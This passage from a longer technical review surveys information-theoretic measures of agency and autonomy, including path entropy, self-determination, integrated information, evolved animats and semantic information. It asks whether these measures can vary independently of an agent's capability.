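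On the original five cells, with a horizon of two steps and no discounting, the best policy makes all available paths equally likely. One of the three paths from the second cell goes through the end and two go through the middle, so from there the agent moves inwards with probability 2/3 and to the end with probability 1/3.

This version avoids the problem that Kappen identified because the number of available actions can differ between states. A dead agent has only one action, staying as it is for ever, so death has a value of zero and the agent avoids it. Using relative entropy would remove this effect. If the reference policy picks evenly among the n available actions, the agent's score at each step becomes H(A|s) − ln n, which is never above zero. An agent that always picks evenly scores exactly zero everywhere, even one step from a fatal fall, so the best policy would be a random walk.

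Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a building with four rooms and food in a corner of each. Every step used some of the agent's energy. The agent built up a reserve and explored all four rooms, but went straight to the food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, and a random walker starved before exploring much of the building. In another test, a simulated mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. It lured the cat around an obstacle, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of cases.

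Kagan and colleagues cite agents of this kind for matching the performance of reward maximisers, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues designed the experiment to produce that match. They made the reward maximisers take some actions at random, and adjusted how often until their average lifetimes matched those of the occupancy agents. They found that agents that survive equally long can differ greatly in how varied their behaviour is, and that adding random actions to a reward maximiser doesn't remove the difference.

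Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, found a similar difference between agents that couldn't see everything. Their grid had food sources in two opposite corners, and an agent had to visit a source to find out whether it held any food. They compared an occupancy agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek both preferred states and observations that reduce their uncertainty. At a setting where the two agents' choices were about equally random and their lifespans were comparable, the occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. The randomness of an agent's individual choices is therefore a poor predictor of how widely it will range.

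The designer still influences the agent's behaviour by deciding what counts as death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also simulated a four-legged robot, which learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump without any reward. But its episode ended whenever its body touched the ground. Without that rule, falling over would have closed off far fewer of its future paths. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues more generally that maximising entropy produces goal-directed behaviour only under the constraint that the agent continues to exist.

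### Path entropy in groups

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (Mann and Garnett, 2014) uses path entropy to predict how groups make decisions. In its simplest example, eight agents each choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, but the agents don't know which is which. If they are equally likely to end up at each of the five final options, about four fifths of them go through the door with more options. Averaging over the two possible layouts gives a 17% chance that all eight choose the same door, compared with 0.8% if each agent tosses a coin.

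The agents don't know which door is better, so they could match this prediction only by copying one another. In a more general version of the model, with many possible futures behind each door, they copy by a simple rule. If five agents have chosen door A and two have chosen door B, the next agent picks A with a probability of (5 + 1)/(5 + 2 + 2), or two thirds.

Mann and Garnett treat the principle as a statement of an observer's ignorance about what the agents will eventually do, without assuming that the agents are trying to keep their options open. They suggest that evolution produced social rules that tend to fit the principle. Behaviour that fits it is therefore weak evidence that an agent is trying to keep its options open.

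### Where the skill comes from

Press coverage of the 2013 paper made broader claims. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* described intelligence as growing out of the drive to control the future, the reverse of the usual science-fiction story. If that were right, agency would be a source of capability, and a highly capable tool with no agency would be harder to build.

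The simulations can't support this order of events because foresight was built into them from the start. To find the force on the cart, a computer used the exact equations of motion to work out where the cart and pole could go from each position, which is most of what a skilled controller needs to know. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might estimate the force by sampling futures from models they have learned. The agents' skill would then depend on those models, as it does for agents that seek empowerment. The four-legged robot is closer to this case because it started without equations and learned by trial and error.

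The formula for the force separates drive from foresight. T_c sets how strongly the system acts, while the gradient depends on predicting the future. With T_c at zero, a program could still calculate which direction would keep the most future paths open and report it, as a route planner does. A system with a high T_c and poor predictions would push hard in useless directions.

Devereux and Turner (2023), in *Environmental Path-Entropy and Collective Motion*, varied the quality of the agents' predictions while keeping their aim the same. The agents moved on an endless plane and saw only each other's outlines. At each step, an agent chose from five possible moves. It looked up to six steps ahead, assuming that the others would carry straight on, and picked the move that led to the most varied future views. The agents formed flocks, although no rule required them to stay together or head the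 same way, and no walls confined them. An agent has the same number of possible move sequences wherever it is, but the number of different views they lead to depends on where the others are.

Devereux and Turner then added random errors to each agent's predictions of how the others would turn. Errors of about 5 to 7 degrees per step made the flock slightly more orderly, probably because the agents' headings did vary by about that much, so the predictions became more realistic. With errors of around 45 degrees, the agents stopped heading in a common direction, even though each still chose the move it predicted would give the most varied views.

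## Autonomy in evolved artificial agents with equal performance

Empowerment and causal path entropy both describe the futures open to a system. Researchers in artificial life, who study simple simulated creatures, more often measure how much a system's next state depends on its own past and how much on its surroundings. They usually call this autonomy. Engineers also use "autonomy" to mean how much an AI system may do without a person's approval, so "self-determination" is less ambiguous.

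Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed to measure it as

A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

Sₙ is the system's state at step n, and Eₙ is the state of its environment. The bar means that the observer already knows what the environment has been doing for the last few steps. A is the number of extra bits that the system's present state then gives about its next one. The same quantity is a difference between two entropies:

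A = H(Sₙ₊₁ | environment's past) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | environment's past, Sₙ)

The first entropy is how unpredictable the system is to someone who knows only its surroundings. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) links it to how many different actions the system might take in the same surroundings. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the system's present state.

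A device that copies its input scores zero, because anyone who knows the input can predict the next state. A device that flips a coin at every step also scores zero, because the next flip has 1 bit of uncertainty given the surroundings and 1 bit given the last flip, and the two entropies cancel. A clock that alternates between "tick" and "tock" scores 1 bit if nobody knows which state it started in, because its surroundings don't help predict its next state but its present state determines it.

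The clock scores one bit for self-determination but has no useful ability, so self-determination and capability are separate by definition, as channel capacity and expected return were. The score depends on what the observer doesn't know. Someone who knows the starting state and has counted the steps can predict the clock fully, and for them its score is zero.

### When a system affects its surroundings

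Suppose the clock controls a lamp, which copies the clock's state one step late. Anyone who can see the lamp can predict the clock's next state, so A falls to zero even though the clock works as before. For systems with full control over their environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the environment and using A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ). This restores the clock's value to 1 bit, but it would be a mistake to use A* for every system. A device that copies an independently blinking lamp also has an A* of 1 bit, because its present state shows where the lamp is in its cycle.

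| Two-state device | A | A* |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a random input | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Flips a coin | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Clock that affects nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Copies a lamp that blinks by itself | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Changes state whenever someone presses a button at random | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The device with the button works like a bedside light with a single switch. Its next state depends on the combination of its present state and whether the button is pressed, and neither alone predicts anything about it. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) describes such cases as synergistic. Bertschinger and colleagues treat them as an unsolved problem because it isn't clear whether to attribute the next state to the system or the environment.

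They also applied their measure to gliders, patterns that move across the grid of the Game of Life simulation, where it is harder to say which cells belong to the system. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) tries newer formulas for self-determination in the same simulation.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a related measure, G-autonomy, that is easier to apply to continuous recordings. It uses Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal's past improves predictions of another. A researcher predicts the system from its environment's past alone, then adds the system's own past and compares the errors. *Assessment of cerebrovascular interactions and control in coronary artery disease patients* takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances. If adding the system's own past cuts the error variance to a quarter, the score is ln 4 = 1.39. For signals that follow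 bell curves, the score is twice the conditional mutual information, which here would be 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The study applied the measure to blood circulation in anaesthetised patients, so a system can have this kind of autonomy without performing a task in any ordinary sense.

### Observing a system and intervening in it

A clock that drives a lamp and a device that copies a blinking lamp produce the same record, in which two things alternate in opposite phase. An observer can't tell from the record which one drives the other, but can find out by holding the lamp on, because the clock will keep ticking and the copier will stop.

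Bertschinger and colleagues defined a causal version of their measure that uses interventions of this kind. It requires knowing how the system and the environment affect each other. Researchers rarely know this about an animal, but they can read it directly from a simulation.

The two versions can differ even when the system has no effect on its environment. For example, a memory cell might keep the last value stored in it, in a task where that value is always zero. Its state never varies, so the observed measure is zero bits. If a researcher instead sets the cell to zero and to one equally often, it keeps either value, so the causal measure is 1 bit. The observed version describes what a system does in a particular task, while the causal version describes what its mechanism could do. Effective empowerment and empowerment differ in much the same way.

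### Φ and the internal share of causes

Neither version depends on whether the system is one thing or several. Two unconnected memory cells that each keep their own state together have 2 bits of causal self-determination. Two cells that swap states at every step also have 2 bits, but each now depends on the other. Integrated information, written Φ (phi), distinguishes between these cases. It comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, but researchers can use it to study a network without accepting the theory's claims about experience.

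The calculation for a small network goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a set of units in their present states, and hold everything outside the set fixed.
2. For each unit and each group of units in the set, work out how far its state narrows down the set's previous and next states.
3. Cut the set in two by replacing the signals that cross from one part to the other with noise, and measure how much the results of step 2 change.
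4. Find the cut that changes them least. The size of that change is Φ.
5. Repeat for every possible set of units, and keep the highest value.

Cutting between the two cells that keep their own states changes nothing, so their Φ is zero. The two cells that swap states have positive Φ because any cut between them removes an influence. In a feed-forward network, signals pass only from inputs towards outputs, so noise on the missing return path has no effect and Φ is zero, no matter how large the network is or how well it performs.

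Another causal measure applies to single actions. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) studied simulated agents whose motors respond to sensors and to hidden units, the internal units between sensors and motors. For each action, they identified the earlier events that were more probable given the motors' states, and calculated how much of the cause came from inside the agent.

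In one example, the first motor is off because one sensor and one hidden unit had both been on. This cause has a strength of 1.415 bits, meaning the motor's state makes the cause 2.67 times as probable as it would otherwise be. One of the cause's two units is hidden, so half of its strength counts as internal. The second motor's state and the combined state of the two motors each have a cause with a strength of 0.415 bits. Both of these causes consist of one sensor and two hidden units, so two thirds of their strength is internal. In total, 1.26 of the 2.25 bits, or 56%, are internal.

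### The path-following experiment

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared these measures in agents that had all solved their task. The agents' brains were networks of simple on/off units, with at most four hidden units. Each brain began with no connections, and mutation and selection shaped its wiring and the rule each unit followed. Agents from separate evolutionary runs could therefore develop the same behaviour with very different brains.

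An agent had to follow a winding path marked with symbols for left and right turns. It earned points for each new place it reached on the path and lost a quarter of a point for each step off it. If it reached the end before time ran out, it also gained a point for each remaining step. Its sensors registered whether it was on the path, off the path or at a turn, and which symbol was there.

Albantakis ran evolution 50 times in each of three conditions:

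| Condition | Turn symbols | Generations | Agents that completed every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory needed | Two, with fixed meanings | 50,000 | 50 of 50 |
| Two changing symbols | Two, with meanings assigned at random in each trial | 150,000 | 31 of 50 |
| Four changing symbols | Four, with meanings assigned at random in each trial | 150,000 | 16 of 50 |

Evolution could build the right response to each symbol into the wiring when meanings were fixed, but when they changed, an agent did best by learning what each symbol meant and remembering it for the rest of the trial. Albantakis took one agent from the end of each run and analysed the 97 that had completed all eight training paths. These agents also completed two paths that were not used in their evolution.

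Observed self-determination was close to 0 bits in the condition without a memory demand and about 1 bit in both others. It varied very little among the agents within a condition. Albantakis calculated it by treating the last four sensor readings as the environment's past and the hidden and motor units as the system. The brains contained no randomness, so the second entropy in the formula was always zero. The measure was therefore the uncertainty that remained about an agent's next state once the last four readings were known.

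The causal version was also higher in the two conditions with changing symbols, but it varied considerably among agents in the same condition. Its correlation with the observed version was 0.70. Φ ranged from zero to clearly positive values among agents that had all succeeded, because every condition produced both feed-forward brains and brains with loops between units. (Every agent had at least one hidden unit that fed back to itself, but a loop within a single unit adds nothing to Φ because there is nowhere to cut it.)

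The share of an action's causes that were internal to the agent also varied widely within each condition. It didn't correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy, and it is the only one Albantakis classifies as a measure of agency.

Two agents from the condition without a memory demand completed every path, but their autonomy scores differed. One had low causal self-determination and a Φ of zero, but a high internal share of causes. The other had intermediate self-determination and Φ, but a low internal share. This is a double dissociation between two measures, so a single underlying "amount of autonomy" can't explain both scores.

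### What the agents' equal success leaves open

The observed measure doesn't show that autonomy and capability are independent, because it changed only when the task did. Albantakis suggests that the 1 bit in the changing-symbol conditions is the agent's memory of what a symbol means. This memory is useful because an agent with fixed responses would tend to turn the wrong way whenever the symbols swapped meanings. The agents with more observed self-determination could therefore probably handle more tasks. Bertschinger's 2009 research summary, also titled *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory in simple systems.

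This explanation doesn't fit every agent. None of the 16 successful agents in the four-symbol condition used both sensors needed to tell all four symbols apart, and two used neither. Those two must have remembered something else, perhaps which way they had just tried to turn.

The stored bit also came from the environment. It counts as the agent's own only because the agent learned it more than four steps earlier. Albantakis notes that the score might fall to zero if the calculation covered more past readings. With a long enough window, only random events inside the agent might count as self-determination. That would be a strange definition of autonomy, because it would exclude an animal's use of what it learned last year.

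Φ varied among agents that performed equally well, but this result follows partly from the definition of Φ. A feed-forward brain has a Φ of zero however well it performs, so Φ and performance had to diverge once brains with and without loops could both solve the task. The experiment's contribution was to show that both kinds of brain evolve.

The causal version of self-determination and the internal share of causes are better evidence, because their definitions don't set them to zero for a whole class of successful agents. But the causal version gives states that an agent never enters during the task the same weight as states it does enter, so some of its variation could come from wiring that didn't affect how the agent followed the path.

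Two agents that complete every path can also perform unequally, because the score includes points for unused time. Albantakis selected agents by completion, and full completion is the ceiling of this test, so the faster agents within a condition might still have differed systematically from the slower ones.

A model of yeast shows how a simple test can miss a benefit of integration. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017) analyses a network of nine proteins that control cell division. Apart from one protein that only provides input, the network is an integrated whole throughout the cycle, with a Φ of 0.431 in its final state. A version with fewer connections goes through the same sequence of states but isn't integrated in every phase. The two perform equally well if the sequence is the test, but the extra connections make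 the full network more robust, and it reaches the correct final state from 378 of its 512 possible starting states.

An agent with a Φ of zero is not necessarily a tool in the AI-safety sense. Albantakis's feed-forward agents sensed the path and chose their own moves to follow it, just as the integrated agents did. A route planner with a Φ of zero could still drive the car. Φ describes how a system's parts affect one another, so a designer who wants an AI to report answers without acting on them would have to restrict its outputs separately.

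### Integration and fitness during evolution

In earlier experiments with similar agents, integration rose with fitness, the score that determines which agents reproduce. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, evolved agents to pass through a series of walls, each with one door. A signal in each doorway indicated whether the next door was to the right, but it vanished once the agent moved on, so the agent had to remember it. Across 64 evolutionary runs, final fitness had a rank correlation of 0.937 with a measure of integrated information. The weakest of the six measures they tested had a correlation of 0.335.

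This result is compatible with Albantakis's because Edlund and colleagues compared agents of very different ability, while Albantakis compared agents that had all completed their paths. Edlund's agents also fell into two groups, since none could score above 70% of the maximum without remembering the doorway signal. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect whether an agent had evolved a memory. Edlund and colleagues also used an earlier formula for integrated information and calculated it from the agents' activity in the maze, so their values aren't directly comparable with Φ in the later study.

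In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) varied how much memory a task required. Their agents played a game in which blocks drifted sideways as they fell, and they had to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each agent had two sensors with a gap between them, so a block one or two units wide could never set off both at once.

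| Task | Catch | Avoid | Average correlation between Φ and fitness | Best score with Φ = 0 | Best score with Φ above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Size 1 | Size 2 | 0.21 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 0.27 | 96.1% | 100% |
| 4 | Sizes 3 and 6 | Sizes 4 and 5 | 0.50 | 89.8% | 97.7% |

In Task 1, a single reading from both sensors is enough to identify a large block, but the agent still needs a little memory to tell which way the block is moving. Of the 13 runs that ended with a perfect agent, seven produced brains with a Φ of zero and six produced integrated ones. In Task 2, where no single reading identifies the size, 16 of 22 perfect agents were integrated. Task 4 requires combining readings from at least three earlier moments, and all eight agents that scored above 90% were integrated.

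The correlations in the table are averages over 50 evolutionary lineages, each followed for 60,000 generations, and individual lineages could show the opposite trend. In one lineage from Task 1, Φ first rose with fitness, but then the brain lost its integration and fitness jumped. The descendants eventually reached a perfect score with a Φ of zero.

These results suggest that a demanding task sets a minimum level of integration, above which agents can vary. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) describe such a pattern in the title of their study of maze agents, *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*. The theorem about empowerment and the power to reach goals likewise guarantees a minimum but no maximum.

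The minimum integration a task requires may depend on brain size. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues allowed only four hidden units, which limits how many past readings a network can combine without loops. They couldn't rule out that four units without integration would be enough for Task 4. A larger feed-forward network could pass old readings along a chain of units, so a designer with plenty of hardware might avoid the loops that the evolved networks needed.

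An agent's Φ can depend on how finely researchers describe it. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, took the best agent from Task 4 and built each of its hidden and motor units out of 10 to 17 smaller logic gates. The agent behaved exactly as before, but they calculated a lower Φ when they described it as 72 small components than when they described it as a network of seven units. Integrated information theory resolves this by using the level with the highest Φ, but the game score gives no reason to prefer one level over another.

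### Autonomy in agents with poorer senses

A body with poor sensors can make an agent's task harder and also raise its measured autonomy. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues found that agents with fewer or less reliable sensors evolved more integrated brains, because they had to use memory to make up for the missing information.

Juel and colleagues tested this with the internal share of causes. They evolved agents in three versions of the falling-block game, with 50 runs of 30,000 generations for each. In total, 49 runs of the basic version (the same as Task 1) and 48 runs with the harder rules of Task 3 produced agents that scored at least 80%. When they kept the basic rules but removed one sensor, only 11 runs did.

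The successful agents with one sensor had a higher internal share of causes than those in the basic version. The agents with the harder rules did not, although their task also required more memory. Juel and colleagues suggest that the harder rules made each action depend on a wider mixture of sensors and hidden units, so both contributed more. They also traced the causes of each action back through up to 15 earlier steps. The chains of causes lasted longer in both difficult versions, but the internal share was again higher only in the agents with one sensor.

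Part of this rise may come from how the share is calculated. An agent with two sensors and four hidden units has four internal units out of six possible causes, or 67%. Removing a sensor leaves four out of five, or 80%, even if each unit's influence is unchanged. A system could therefore score as more autonomous just because it has fewer sensors, which is not what people usually mean by agency.

### Autonomy while an agent learns

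The brains of all these agents stayed fixed during their lives. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) measured self-determination at successive points while agents learned by trial and error. They pointed out that two agents can earn the same reward even if one reacts to what it sees and the other relies on what it remembers.

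To tell these agents apart, they divided the information about an agent's next state into four parts: what is available only from the agent's present state, only from the environment, from either, and only from the two together. A and A* both count the part that comes only from the agent. A adds the part that needs both sources, while A* adds the part that either could provide. In the earlier table of devices, the clock's bit comes only from the clock, the bit of the device that copies a blinking lamp is available from either source, and the bit of the device with the button needs both.

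One of the two experiments used a grid of 25 squares where food appeared in the corners and each move carried a small penalty. The training method didn't give the agent an internal state that the researchers could measure, so they defined one from its policy. In the other experiment, a neural network had to memorise a repeating sequence of actions and imitate it, and the researchers treated the network's memory as its internal state.

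Ingel and colleagues found that particular parts of the information correlated strongly with reward. The agents' task was to imitate a memorised sequence, which an agent can't do well without using its memory, so the correlation doesn't show that self-determination rises with skill in general. A task that rewarded quick reactions to unpredictable events might produce the opposite correlation.

The researchers also disturbed the agents' observations and found that the same kind of analysis predicted how the agents' behaviour would change. An agent that relies on memory can continue a familiar sequence when its sensors fail, while one that reacts to each observation is more likely to make mistakes. Two agents that earn equal reward under normal conditions could therefore have different self-determination scores and perform differently with faulty sensors. Their autonomy would then be separate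 from their reward in one environment but still related to their capability across many environments.

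## Measures based on self-maintenance: cells, protocells and machines

Many theoretical biologists would say that an agent keeps itself in existence by its own activity, so things can go well or badly for it. A bacterium dies if it fails to find food, so finding food is good for it even though nobody set it that task. These biologists wouldn't count the simulated agents in Albantakis's path-following experiment as agents, however far they determine their own states. A simulated agent lost a quarter of a point for each step off the path, but it went on existing as before, and the loss affected only its chance of being chosen to reproduce.

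An organism can maintain itself while its material changes. *The Nature of Organization in Living Systems* (Márquez-Zacarías, Ortiz-Muñoz and Bingham, 2025) describes organisms as open to matter and energy but closed in their organization: molecules come and go, while the processes that rebuild them continue. Self-maintenance doesn't require reproduction either, since a mule has no offspring but maintains itself as well as a horse does. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (Shirt-Ediss, 2016) contrasts this autonomy view, which looks at how a cell holds itself together from moment to moment, with the evolutionary view, which looks at what happens across generations. The evolutionary view dominates research on protocells, simple chemical compartments that may have preceded the first cells.

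### Information that a system needs to survive

Persistence alone would be a poor measure of agency, because rocks outlast bacteria. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed to measure how much a system's survival depends on what it knows about its surroundings. They call this semantic information, and the calculation goes as follows:

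1. Choose the system, its environment, their starting probabilities and a length of time, τ.
2. Choose a viability function, V, which says how fully the system still exists at time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use V = −H(X), where H(X) is the entropy of the system's state at that time.
3. Calculate V when the system starts with its actual information about the environment.
4. Scramble that information by pairing systems with environments at random, and calculate V again. The fall in V is the value of the information.
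5. Scramble only part of the information, by making the system unable to tell certain states of the environment apart. Find the version that keeps the fewest bits while leaving V unchanged. The bits that remain are the semantic information.

The last step separates information that helps a system survive from information that doesn't. Suppose food is in one of two equally likely places, and a system has stored which one. It has also stored 1,000 bits about its surroundings that have no effect on its survival. It has 1,001 bits of mutual information with its environment but only 1 bit of semantic information.

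Entropy is a plausible stand-in for death because there are far more ways to be dead than alive. By one estimate that Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite, only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium makes a living bacterium. So if a bacterium's state is very uncertain, it is almost certainly dead. But low entropy doesn't mean that a system is working, since a machine that always jams in the same position has an entropy of zero.

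Scrambling also distinguishes organisms from other things that last. Rocks moved to different fields crumble no faster over the next year. A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy from warm water, but it would last just as well over the next hour if it were moved above another warm sea. A bird that has hidden food for the winter is likely to starve in an unfamiliar forest, because its memories of the hiding places no longer help it find food.

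### A forager that seeks food and one that avoids it

Kolchinsky and Wolpert tried the calculation on a simulated agent in a row of five locations. The agent starts in the middle, and one piece of food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent knows where the food is, moves towards it, and eats once the food is at most one location away. If it goes five steps without eating, it dies.

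Knowing which of five equally likely places holds the food takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. But an agent in the middle can eat at once if the food is in any of the three central places, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so knowing which is true takes 1.37 bits, which is the agent's semantic information.

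In a second version, the agent has the same information but moves away from the food:

| | Seeks food | Avoids food |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the environment | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Semantic information | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Value of the information | 22.1 bits | −13.7 bits |
| Value per bit of mutual information | 9.5 | −5.9 |

The value is negative for the second agent because its knowledge harms it. It starves whenever the food is at either end, and would do better with a random belief, which would sometimes send it towards the food by mistake. Its semantic information is still 1.37 bits because step 5 counts every bit whose loss would raise or lower viability.

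Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest using semantic information to measure the degree to which something is an autonomous agent, but they leave open which measure of it to use. That choice determines whether agency can differ from capability. If agency is the amount of semantic information, the two foragers have equal agency, even though one always survives and the other dies 40% of the time. If agency is the value of the information, it rises with skill at staying alive, so a clumsy organism is by definition less of an agent.

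The value also depends on the entropy assigned to the dead state, which has nothing to do with the forager's behaviour. Kolchinsky and Wolpert set it to 100 bits. Under the model's rules, about a quarter of food-seeking agents with scrambled information would starve, so the value should be in the low twenties. If the dead state had 1,000 bits, the value for the same agent would be roughly ten times as high.

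LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, found a similar gap between information and success in a simple controller with a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator. They proved that the controller can't regulate successfully unless a minimum amount of information passes through it. But they constructed controllers with identical information profiles, some of which regulated successfully while others failed.

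### Information gathered along the way

The forager starts with information about where the food is, but a bacterium has to keep measuring its surroundings. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the flow of information from the environment Y to the system X, measured by the transfer entropy I(Yₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ). This is how much the environment's state helps predict the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. The self-determination measure of Bertschinger and colleagues is instead how much the system's own state adds to the prediction once the environment is known. A bacterium that responds closely to chemical gradients could therefore have a lot of semantic information and little self-determination.

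*Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) summarises a talk by Maurizio Magarini on models of bacteria that swim along such gradients. The bacteria could survive best without maximising their mutual information with their surroundings, and their viability was more closely related to transfer entropy.

*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) measures viability as a forager's lifetime. Scrambling some of the forager's information had little or no effect, but past a threshold each further loss shortened its life. In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) report similar thresholds in Daisy-World, a model of a planet whose living things regulate its climate, and in networks of linked oscillators. These results all come from models. Experiments on synthetic cells were still proposals when Bartlett and colleagues wrote.

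The theory is meant to find goals that belong to the system itself, but in practice the researcher chooses the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit this, but reply that a viability function, unlike an ordinary goal, applies to anything from a rock to a galaxy, and that a system usually has to exist to achieve anything else. They also hope that researchers will eventually derive the function from a system's dynamics. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, already call viability "an emergent property" of the dynamics, although for the forager, at least, the modellers decided what counted as death.

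### Separate metrics for autonomy, agency and intelligence

Semantic information puts agency on a single scale. In June 2026 López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, divided it up, partly because a flame, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour for quite different reasons. They distinguish four conditions, add intelligence as a fifth property, and propose six metrics:

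| Property | What the system has to do | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Rebuild the structures that keep it going | Semantic Closure Index (SCI) |
| Goal-directedness | Respond to disturbances in ways that favour its survival | No formula |
| Agency | Act in light of possible futures, using internal structures that it maintains itself | SCI, Measurement–Control Complementarity (MCC) and Anticipatory Modulation Index (AMI) together |
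| Open-endedness | Create new ways of sensing and acting | Affordance Reconstruction Rate (ARR) and Syntactic Open-endedness (SO) |
| Intelligence | Gain skills efficiently while staying viable | Viability-Corrected Skill Acquisition (VCSA) |

SCI concerns what López-Díaz and Gershenson call interpreters, the parts that turn a signal into an effect. A receptor that makes a bacterium change direction is one. The formula is

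SCI = Σ W(i) c(i) f(i) / Σ W(i)

The weight W(i) is how much the system's viability depends on interpreter i. c(i) is 1 if the system's own processes make or maintain the interpreter, and 0 otherwise. f(i) is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and control, and 0 otherwise. If a cell makes interpreters that carry three quarters of the total weight and a host supplies the rest, the cell's SCI is 0.75. A thermostat's SCI is 0 because a factory made its sensor and switch.

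MCC measures how strongly sensing and acting depend on each other. It is the average of two mutual informations, one between present sensing and later action and the other between present action and later sensing, both conditioned on the system's internal state and viability. Engineered control systems can score high on MCC, so López-Díaz and Gershenson don't treat MCC without SCI as evidence of agency.

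AMI measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by learning its internal states, when the observer already knows the system's history, surroundings and sensor readings. Better prediction alone could reflect a coincidence, so the researcher also has to disrupt those states and check that the system gets worse at acting to preserve its future viability.

ARR is the number of new links between sensing and acting that a system creates per unit of time. A link counts only if the system lacked it before, shows it again in repeated trials, maintains it internally and gains or reorganises viable actions through it. SO tests whether a system keeps producing novelty that no fixed, finite description could generate.

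VCSA adapts François Chollet's measure of how efficiently an AI system learns new skills. It divides the improvement in performance by the weighted amounts of data, energy, development and time used, and counts improvement only while the system meets a standard of viability. This definition of intelligence includes survival, so a program with no viability of its own has no meaningful VCSA, however well it performs. Testing whether agency can vary independently of capability would require an ordinary skill score instead.

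López-Díaz and Gershenson say that they have developed and tested SO in other work. The other five metrics are proposals without values for any real system, so the predictions are loose. A conventional machine may have high task skill and low SCI, while a cell may have high SCI and viability but a lower ARR. A collective of cells may have a high ARR if it can reorganise how it senses and acts after a disturbance. López-Díaz and Gershenson expect *Physarum*, a slime mould that coordinates its behaviour without a nervous system, to have a higher MCC than artificial vesicles, which are polymer compartments that grow and reproduce. They expect the vesicles to have a low SCI and a weak AMI, since reproducing doesn't require anticipating anything. They make no firm prediction for xenobots, small machines built from living cells, because it isn't clear how much of a xenobot's organisation its makers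 imposed.

Measuring these systems would test the metrics more than it would test our judgments about which systems are agents. López-Díaz and Gershenson write that if the vesicles scored as strongly agentive, the metrics would be too permissive. But a researcher who adjusted the metrics until vesicles scored low and cells scored high couldn't then use the scores as evidence that cells are agents and vesicles are not.

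### A bacterium and a game-playing program

A bacterium and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, appear to form a double dissociation on these measures. The bacterium makes its own receptors and needs the information they provide to survive, but it can't play Go. AlphaZero plays Go better than any person. Scrambling its information about the board would make it lose the game, but its computer would run as well as before, so the value of that information for its survival is zero. Its SCI is also zero, because engineers built and maintain everything it runs on.

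As with the route planner, the result depends on the task. If the task were to find sugar in a drop of water, the bacterium would score higher on both measures. The result also depends on the viability function. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory to an engineered system, and defines semantic information as what a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence". If winning is the goal, most of AlphaZero's information about the board becomes semantic information. The theory therefore distinguishes the bacterium from AlphaZero only if the viability function includes survival and excludes assigned goals.

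Even with survival as the standard, AlphaZero's score could change with its circumstances. If its developers deleted any version that lost too often, its knowledge of the board would affect whether it still existed after a year, though not after a single game. It would then have semantic information over the longer timescale. Its SCI would stay at zero, since winning games doesn't build computers.

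### Whether the criterion excludes software

A survival criterion can seem to settle whether AI systems are agents before anyone measures anything. Programs run on hardware that people make, power and repair. If an agent must make its own parts, then no ordinary program is an agent, whatever it plans or does, and "AI systems lack agency" only restates the definition.

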